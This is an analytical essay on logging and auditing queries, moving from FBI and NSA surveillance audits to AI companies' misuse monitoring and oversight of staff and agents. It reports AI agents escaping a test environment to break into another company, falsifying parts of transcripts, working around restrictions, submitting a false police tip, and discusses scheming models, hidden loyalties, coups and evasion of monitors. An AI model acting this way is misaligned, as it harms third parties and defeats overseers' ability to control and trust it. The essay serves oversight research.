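This is an illustration, not an estimate of what the FBI missed, because the samples do not represent all its searches. Most of the 11,165 searches came from the review of 19 FBI offices. Leaving out the 37 errors by one user would raise the break-even number from 1.5 million to about 3.5 million. Only 498 came from a random sample across the FBI, which covered two months and contained two mislabelled searches. With so few errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 1.4%, which puts the break-even number between about 630,000 and 19 million.

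The FISA Court's own figures also vary widely. The error rate was about 5.7% in the reviews the court discussed in April 2023, 2.3% in those it discussed in April 2024, and 7.5% in those it discussed in September 2024, when the sample was smaller and one office made a disproportionate share of the mistakes. These rates include mistakes in both directions. Labelling a search for a foreigner as American does no harm to Americans' privacy, since it only gives the search extra protection. In March 2025 the court concluded that the FBI still needed to keep more accurate records.

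An AI company faces the same problem when a classifier decides which prompts a person will review. The company could review every prompt that scores above its threshold and still not know how many attacks scored lower. To find out, it would have to examine a random sample of the prompts that the classifier let through.

### How misuse came to light elsewhere

Cases from the NSA and the police show when a log is likely to expose misuse and when someone has to find it another way.

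An internal NSA audit from May 2012 found that offices in the Washington area had broken rules on collecting, storing, searching or sharing protected communications 2,776 times in a year. Most of these incidents were accidental, and many had nothing to do with searches. The agency found them through its own records, and automated alerts accounted for most of the discoveries in the first quarter of 2012. The public learned of the audit only because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it to The Washington Post, which published it in August 2013.

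Deliberate misuse came to light in more varied ways. In September 2013 the NSA's Inspector General, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. In one, a man in the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system. An audit of the search records caught him four days later. In another, a civilian employee searched for the phone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003 and listened to some of their calls. The NSA found out because a woman he was involved with suspected that he was listening to her calls and told a colleague. Other employees confessed. One had arranged surveillance of a foreign number she found in her husband's phone. Another, who had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004, admitted it in 2011 before a lie-detector test.

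The difference between four days and five years is a good reason to audit search records. But the man who confessed in 2011 had gone undetected for seven years. The letter covers only people who were caught, so it cannot show what share of deliberate misuse an audit would find.

In April 2017 the FISA Court described a larger failure. Since 2011 its rules had banned NSA analysts from using Americans' identifiers to search the Section 702 data that the agency collected from the internet's main cables. Two internal reviews of search records found that analysts had often done so anyway. In one tool, over a six-month period, analysts used the identifiers of certain Americans who were already under surveillance through other parts of the law, and about 85% of those searches broke the rules.

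The log exposed these violations, but the government did not mention them at a court hearing on October 4, 2016, and disclosed them only on October 24. The court blamed an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA for the delay. The reviews were also incomplete because they left out systems that could search the same data but were not connected to the agency's query audit system. As with the participants filter eight years later, auditors could see only the searches in their records.

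Police searches of licence-plate cameras are a more recent example. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an analysis of more than 12 million searches of a camera network run by the company Flock Safety. Over 3,900 agencies made the searches between December 2024 and October 2025. The group found that more than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests. These searches were in the log, but they were exposed only after people outside the police obtained it through public records requests.

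The reasons officers gave in those logs were only sometimes informative. Some officers named a protest, which does not prove that the search was improper, since they may have been investigating a crime there. Many others wrote only something like "investigation". In May 2025 the news site 404 Media found an entry for a Texas officer's search of cameras across the country for a woman. The stated reason was that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family was worried about her safety, but police records released later showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus. Reporters learned of the search from the log, but they needed the case file to test the sheriff's explanation.

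### Counting an AI system's queries

An AI company should define what counts as a query before it measures how many of its queries follow the rules. Otherwise it could report excellent compliance while leaving out an important kind of request.

The definition of a query should depend on what the system does, regardless of what the user sees on the screen. One workable rule would count a query each time a model receives input and produces output, and each time a tool searches data for the model. Clicking a button marked "summarise this thread" would count as a query because it sends text to a model, but sorting finished summaries by date would not. The Justice Department's lawyers made the same distinction when they asked whether the participants filter ran a new search or only sorted old results.

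Automated searches are the easiest to leave out of query logs, because no person types them. The FISA Court's 2025 opinion describes an NSA system that could search Section 702 data using identifiers approved for surveillance under a separate presidential order, without anyone confirming that the searches met the Section 702 standard. The government argued that the order's rules were in practice strict enough to guarantee that they did. The court was not fully persuaded and asked for more information, including whether the system could search for Americans. The opinion also discusses automatic alerts at the FBI that marked certain items in the data and may have run queries to do so. The FBI could not tell which marks the alerts had made, so it did not know how much data it had wrongly kept because of them.

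AI agents create this problem on a much larger scale. If the engineer at the water company asks an agent to plan the winter maintenance, the agent might open forty inspection reports, call a second model to summarise each one, and send part numbers to a supplier's search tool. The office assistant's log might show only the engineer's prompt, which would look innocent even if one of the reports contained hidden instructions that made the agent search for staff passwords. The log should include an entry for each of the agent's sub-requests, linked to the instruction that started the task.

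A company can check whether its log is complete by comparing it with a count from another source. Billing records are an obvious choice because AI companies often charge by the token. Suppose one day's log contains requests totalling 40 million tokens, but the billing system charged for 46 million. The missing 6 million might be calls to a second model, sent to the provider by a route that the log did not cover, as can happen with Amazon's log for its customers.

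Billing records can reveal requests missing from the log only if the two are counted independently. If the billing system takes its numbers from the log, they will match however many requests are missing. Billing records also reveal little about use by a company's own staff, who may not be charged for using its models. To check staff use, the company could compare the log with records of how long its AI chips ran and how much work they did. Those records are harder to avoid, because a model cannot answer without using a chip, but they are less exact. Requests vary in length, some fail partway through, and chips also run tests and training.

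If the comparison of token totals is accurate only to within 1%, 460,000 tokens could go missing unnoticed on a day with 46 million. That is enough for hundreds of short conversations, and a thief or a dishonest employee may need only one. Comparing totals also can't detect requests logged with the wrong label, which only sampling can find. Cryptography can help show that nobody has altered an entry, but it can't by itself detect a request that the software never recorded.

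Two checks that take less work would help with the remaining gaps. Auditors can send test requests through every button, tool and agent and see whether each request appears in the log. They can also sit beside people using the system, which is how the Justice Department's lawyers found functions that their audits had missed.

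## How AI companies monitor their customers' queries

AI companies receive millions of messages a day, so, unlike the FBI's auditors, they need software to choose which conversations their staff will read. They have caught hackers, fraudsters and propagandists this way and published some of the cases. The number of offenders they miss is much harder to estimate, and outsiders know most of the cases only from the companies' own reports.

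### From an alert to a ban

Monitoring starts with a classifier that scores exchanges. A high score can lead the company to block the exchange, send it to a reviewer, or both. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The water company engineer's question about switching off pumps scored below the threshold for review, so nobody would read it at this stage.

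The company then stores the conversation for a limited time, such as the 30 days that Anthropic requires for its most capable models. During that time, software can search for patterns across many conversations and accounts. This second check might pick out the engineer's question if twenty other accounts had asked the same thing about other water companies that night.

At OpenAI, trained reviewers read a flagged exchange along with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier behaviour, because software may not fully capture what a user intended. They can dismiss the alert, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. OpenAI may also close a banned user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. It investigates the small number of cases that suggest serious danger more deeply, and may then report them to the police. Companies can treat lesser breaches more lightly, for example by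 starting with a warning. Anthropic generally does not remove an account for a single request for sexually explicit content (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Specialist investigators handle organised misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they work out what the user did and how, identify who was responsible if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's safeguards. Some of their leads come from outside partners or public sources, and investigators can follow these up by checking the logs for what the suspect asked. Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous kinds of user.

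Human reviewers are scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Investigators also tend to find only what they are looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not see how many users were having disturbing conversations with its chatbot. Many of those conversations were presumably in OpenAI's records, but its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

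### What storage adds to immediate screening

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss a fraud that spans thousands of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these invented people talking with at least 25,000 users. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep talking. But its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. An investigator had to connect the exchanges with one another and with the business behind them to see the fraud.

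Storing queries also lets a company investigate questions it had not thought of when the queries arrived. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have served harmful purposes as well as medical ones. Anthropic's biological classifier had let similar work on toxins through by design. The company built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and the classifier cannot detect what an expert intends to do with a new compound.

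A company can gain some of this benefit without keeping full conversations. OpenAI tested a system that gives ChatGPT short summaries of safety-related points from a user's earlier conversations. Safe responses increased by 52% in cases about harming others and by 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. Because each summary covers only one user, the summaries would not help an investigator notice that fifty accounts were working together.

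### Clio, a tool for studying conversations in bulk

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns across conversations without having its staff read them. Clio uses AI models to turn a large sample of chats into a list of the things people are using Claude for:

1. For each conversation, a model writes down a few facts, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out anything private.
2. The software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together.
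3. It discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. A model then checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts see the groups and their summaries, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. The engineer's question might be in a group called "advise on the security of industrial equipment", with no sign that she or her employer had asked it.

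Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. They estimated that a run would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. At that price, a billion would cost about $490,000. Anthropic was testing its own tool, and the test on artificial chats did not measure how much real misuse Clio finds.

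The privacy result also does not apply to the version of Clio that Anthropic uses to catch offenders. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic needs to identify offenders in order to ban them. The engineer's privacy would then depend on who has access to the results and on the rules they follow.

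This version of Clio found a large group of accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. Clio also found many accounts using the same complicated prompt to get Claude to take part in sexual role-play, and a few accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, it caught several attempts at misuse that a search for matching text would have missed.

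Clio can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation in a random sample was, then compared its ratings with the safety classifiers' flags. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless conversations about CVs, network security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it could not reveal anything that both Claude and the classifiers had missed.

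Clio's most serious limitation is that it finds only patterns across groups of similar conversations, so it would miss one person asking a single question that would help them make a weapon. It also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent, and it leaves out customers with zero data retention. Clio can put innocent users in a suspicious group, which is one reason Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on its results.

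Clio's privacy protections offer no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. OpenAI uses a related method to find faults in its own models. AI judges read millions of conversations, explain what the model did wrong and quote the evidence. The quotes make the findings easier to check than Clio's summaries, but they may also let someone see parts of a user's conversation.

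### What the published cases reveal

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company had banned. The Russians were mainly trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to forge some documents, but mostly to write reports to their superiors about what they had done. In one report they said they had posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

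These reports were close to a confession, but the operators were writing to their bosses and had reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI compared their claims with outside evidence and found that they had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The story about the schools has more outside support. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) points to a Peruvian news report that one such event took place. It also links to a Polish article about the event, which prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. Press coverage can confirm that a school held the event, but only OpenAI's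 account of the chats connects it to Russia.

The Iranian campaign left more public evidence. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI did not name the outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), but reporters identified some of them. NPR found one of the invented journalists in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of them in the Middle East Monitor, which has since taken down the author pages. Outsiders can therefore check that the articles exist, but they have to take OpenAI's word that the operators used ChatGPT and appeared to be in Iran. OpenAI could not identify the operators, but thought the campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire.

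Sometimes the log provides only the first clue. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with prompts for social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. ChatGPT had not written the articles on the institute's website, so the log could not show where they came from. OpenAI's staff checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, with some credited to the wrong author. They could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected with a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

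The public can check much less about Anthropic's biology cases. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to change how well it spreads and evades immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent their questions through a zero data retention service, which hid the contents. But the platform's developers had used Claude to help build it, through other accounts that this service did not cover.

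Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and research techniques. It said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm, and that naming them could put them in danger. Those are good reasons, but outsiders can't check the story without these details. In the dating-app case, by contrast, Anthropic published the apps' names, web domains and a network address. Anthropic also has a reason to publish biology cases in which zero data retention caused trouble, because the same report argues that safe access to its models in this field requires storing customers' queries.

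### Why most alerts can be false

The published cases concern people who were probably guilty. To find them, a company may have to look at many more innocent people than guilty ones, even if its classifier is very accurate. A simple calculation shows why. Its numbers are all assumptions, not measurements of any company's system.

Suppose a company handles a billion conversations a day, and 1,000 of them are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

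1,000 × 95% = 950 true alerts

999,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. If a person spent ten minutes on each alert, the company would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

Suppose the company runs a second check on everything the classifier flagged. This check catches 90% of the harmful conversations that reach it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It leaves 855 true alerts (950 × 90%) and about 1,000 false ones.

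| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 950 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.1% | About 21,000 |
| After the second check | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% | About 39 |

The second check makes human review practical. In exchange, the company misses 145 harmful conversations a day instead of 50.

This result depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. If the same Dungeons & Dragons monsters confuse both, the second check will repeat many of the first one's errors. If it dismissed only 90% of the false alerts instead of 99.9%, about 100,000 would remain, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reach a reviewer would be real.

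Stored conversations can help because they give the second check different evidence. The classifier might flag the engineer's question because of its wording, while the second check could draw on months of earlier questions about pump maintenance from her account. That is a better argument for keeping logs than the size of the problem alone. But the company then has to search through an innocent person's history to clear her.

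The share of alerts that are true depends just as much on the actual number of harmful conversations, which a company can't easily find out. If there were 10,000 a day instead of 1,000, the same two checks would produce 8,550 true alerts and still about 1,000 false ones, so about 90% of the alerts would be true.

### Offenders who avoid the logs

Critics can object that monitoring works worst against the most capable offenders, who can split a task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them across several accounts or companies. They can also download a model and run it on their own computers, where no AI company logs their queries.

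Anthropic's own report supports much of this objection. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform, the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through services with zero data retention. In another case, Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. In a third case, criminals stole an AI access key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so an investigator who went by the account name alone would have suspected the victim.

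Evidence is also split up when a customer uses several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts, but any resulting videos would have been in those companies' logs.

Many offenders are careless, including some who work for governments. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that Russian operatives were using AI to save themselves work and that this "helped get them caught". KPBS (2025) reported a similar case from the year before, in which the people running an influence operation used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they had set it up and run it. Their behaviour on social media closely matched the description. Bot Mutiny reports that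 OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years.

Splitting work across accounts can also leave a pattern, such as the identical prompts that Clio found. In one of its biology cases, Anthropic found that an account had logged in through the same internet connections as a group of accounts the company had already banned.

People who keep misusing a model also give the company many chances to catch them. Suppose the company has only a 10% chance of detecting each harmful conversation, and each chance is independent of the others. After 20 conversations, the chance that it has detected at least one is:

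1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the offender spread those conversations over 20 accounts, one detection would expose only one account. The company would need stored records to find the other 19.

Monitoring can push offenders towards less useful models even when it doesn't stop them. Anthropic found that a researcher planning to engineer bird flu viruses had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing the study. Someone who switches to a downloadable model also gives up whatever advantage the monitored model had, though for many tasks that advantage may be small.

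Logs are most useful against people who need a model's help repeatedly, such as fraudsters and propagandists. They are much less useful against an expert who needs one dangerous answer and knows how to make the question look innocent. By the time a reviewer reads that conversation, the expert already has the answer, so only blocking the request could have prevented the harm.

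## Logging company staff, officials and AI agents

AI company staff who can use unreleased models with the safeguards switched off have little need for the tricks that customers use to avoid monitoring. Officials may use a model on a government network that the model's maker cannot monitor, and AI agents often work with little supervision. The case for logging these groups is stronger than for logging ordinary customers, but only if someone independent reads the logs in time.

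### Why insiders are the strongest case

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first and never to release some of them. Outsiders would then know little about what these systems could do or who was using them. Companies want to catch customers who misuse public models, but there may be nobody to stop an executive who misuses an unreleased one.

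Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly use a scheming AI system, one that secretly pursues its own goals, to help build its successors. The second is that a few people might use a very capable system to gain economic and political power without anyone noticing.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, looks at how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Forethought considers company leaders, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and civil servants, any of whom could refuse. Forethought describes three ways AI could weaken that protection. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, a model could have secret loyalties, or a few people could get exclusive access to abilities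 useful in a coup, such as strategic planning and cyberattack.

Stix and colleagues want each company to address such risks by writing down which staff and which AI systems may use an advanced model, and under what conditions. The company would enforce these rules through technical monitoring and human review, and share the rules with selected outsiders, including government agencies. An auditor could then check queries against a written rule, as Justice Department lawyers do with the FBI's searches.

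The risks Forethought describes would leave different traces. A record of who ran which model, and with how much computing power, could reveal exclusive access. The standing instructions given to AI agents might show that they answered to one person. But a loyalty trained into a model might leave nothing in the query log until the model acted on it, so investigators would also need training records and tests of the model.

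*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that companies log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming and other problems, and follow up on what they find. As models improve, companies would add software that can intervene immediately in the most urgent cases.

Logging staff is also more practical than logging the public, at least for prompts that people type. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees who each send 100 prompts a day, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them:

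3,000 × 100 × 0.1% = 300 false alerts a day

If each alert took ten minutes to review, six or seven reviewers could read all the alerts from staff. Under the same assumptions, a billion public conversations would require about 21,000 reviewers. This advantage shrinks quickly once staff use agents. If each employee's agents made 10,000 requests a day, there would be 30,000 false alerts a day, enough work for about 625 reviewers.

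The real rate of false alerts could be much higher, because safety researchers write prompts that look like attacks as part of their job. If researchers gave a written reason for using a model without its safeguards, reviewers could compare the prompts with the project they had named. Written reasons also helped the FBI's auditors.

### When senior insiders control the log

A company can log a junior researcher's queries without much difficulty, but logging the chief executive's is harder because the people who run the logging system work for the chief executive. A leader could order an exemption, use an unlogged copy of the model, or read the log to find out who is investigating. Tamper-evident storage would not prevent any of these.

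Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to supervise internal use. A team of employees would test each system and restrict access to it, and an independent board would decide whether staff may use the system and for what. They say a board of outside experts would have fewer conflicts of interest than one made up of employees, but could fail if others have the power to overrule or disband it. They cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

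Stix and colleagues suggest that government officials could fill the board once AI systems become a national security concern, which would make it harder for an executive to act alone. But Forethought's list of likely plotters also includes heads of state and military officials. A log that only the company and the government can read would be of little use if the two were working together.

A log has some value even when a dishonest leader controls it, because the leader probably has to ask an engineer to switch it off, and the engineer may refuse or tell someone. But Forethought's argument about loyal AI workers applies here too. If AI agents maintain the logging system and obey only the leader, the leader no longer needs the engineer.

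monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test what the companies claim about their monitoring. One such claim would be that it covers every internal use of a model. Evaluators who checked this properly might notice that an executive's account was missing. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. But the proposal is about catching agents that misbehave, and evaluators can work inside a company only for as long as its leaders let them.

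Companies have said much less about detecting wrongdoing by their own leaders. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* covered harm caused largely by its models' actions and left out threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central part. Much of what AI companies have since published about internal monitoring is also about misbehaving models.

### What companies monitor internally

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reviewed its coding agents' work after each session. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), one of OpenAI's models read the agents' actions and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. The model looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's wishes or with the company's security and compliance rules. Checking against the user's wishes would miss an agent that obeyed a dishonest employee, so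 the system could catch that employee only by detecting that the request itself broke a company rule.

By October, OpenAI wanted to catch problems early enough to intervene. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, which are used to check a model's internal calculations for warning signs. The later stages are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI now monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found weaknesses in the system as it existed through July 21, 2026.

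Monitoring real work can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. It paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. The failures were probably easier to notice because few people were using the model at the time.

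Anthropic already reviewed its internal coding agents' work after the fact. In August 2026, it extended this review to most other internal use of agents built on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a new classifier for tests of its models. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, though these may not stop someone determined to get around them.

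Companies have to be careful about using the same monitors in training. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier before using it in training. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring methods are new and their limits not yet well understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

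Agents may also alter the records that investigators rely on. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Agents should therefore be unable to write to the copy of the log that auditors use.

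Henry also quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. That is a good argument for reading agents' logs as they arrive. But OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what the agents had done, so the case is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch something unfamiliar.

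### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as Anthropic had instructed. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

The police learned that an AI model had written the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The spam label, which was unrelated to Anthropic's log, kept detectives from following a false lead.

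Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the warning, a delay the police called unacceptable. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what Claude had done, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with several others. In the others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. On another government website, it submitted forms instead of stopping before submission.

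Anthropic worked out what Claude had been trying to do, which restrictions it had got around and whose websites were involved. It notified each government agency and briefed the White House. It found that most of the cases involved what it calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, but it withheld the organisations' names and some of the details, so outsiders cannot check most of the cases. They can check more of the Philadelphia case because the police had their own record.

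After the review, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting off access is more dependable than reading the log faster, because a model with no connection cannot submit a form. But it also prevents Anthropic from testing how its models behave on live websites.

Anthropic had also been slow to find more serious incidents. In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some relevant transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case that dated from January.

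Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These searches are good evidence for keeping agents' records for a long time. If Anthropic had deleted the January transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the fourth incident in August or told those affected. But the transcripts had existed for about seven months before anyone found the problem in them. Anthropic said in August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not give the size of the sample. If the sample had been a random 1%, the chance of including at least one of four bad transcripts would have been:

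1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%

Reading every transcript on the same day would have been a great improvement, since Anthropic could have called the Philadelphia police the next morning. Stopping Claude from submitting the form would have required a check that ran before the submission and could recognise the problem. A classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment might not flag an ordinary form on a website that the model had permission to visit.

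An alert is also useful only if reviewers take it seriously. When Anthropic examined the environments it uses to train its models, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

### Officials' chatbot histories as public records

Outsiders can read some officials' queries under public-records laws, but they usually cannot read those of an AI company's staff. In March 2025, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. His department had refused an earlier request because his history mixed personal and official use. It released the official part after the magazine narrowed its request.

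The public learned more about how officials work from ChatGPT conversations in two Washington State cities. In August 2025, the broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported on thousands of pages of conversations by staff in Everett and Bellingham, who had used ChatGPT for tasks including drafting policy documents and emails to residents. Cascade PBS later reported that a Bellingham employee had asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would exclude a competing supplier. Without the prompt, the finished requirements might have looked like ordinary technical conditions.

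Journalists can obtain such conversations only if someone has kept them. Washington's state archives advises agencies to treat staff's work-related exchanges with AI tools as public records and to decide how long to keep each one based on its content. A request to correct spelling might have little lasting value, while one that shaped a policy might need to be available for years. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom of information law, says the law can cover official information in a private account. Deleting information to prevent its release is a crime once someone has asked for it, but if an official routinely deletes chats before anyone asks, there may be nothing to release.

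American federal law requires officials who do government business through a private messaging account to copy or forward the messages to an official account within 20 days. The law defines these messages as communications between individuals, which a conversation with a chatbot is not, so the 20-day rule may not apply to it. The conversation may still be a federal record that the agency has to preserve.

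For some government systems, the agency holds the only log. In January 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, which American agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud under their own security controls. WIRED reported that in March 2026, during a legal dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic told a court it could not see the prompts that military staff entered into Claude. Governments have good reasons to keep suppliers out of classified work, but the supplier's investigators then cannot notice misuse, and secrecy exemptions will usually prevent journalists from getting the log. Someone with clearance and independence from the agency, such as an inspector general or a court, would have to read it.

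### How much privacy insiders can expect

Officials and researchers have weaker grounds than private users for objecting to having their work logged. An official who uses a chatbot to rank benefit claims is exercising power over other people, while a private user who asks about a divorce or an illness is not. A researcher who uses an unreleased model without safeguards has accepted special access as part of a job and can ask personal questions on another service.

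The privacy objection still applies at work. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read personal messages he sent from a work account. The court found that Romanian judges had failed to establish whether the employer had warned him beforehand that it might read them. An AI company that logs its staff's queries should at least tell them what it records and who may read it.

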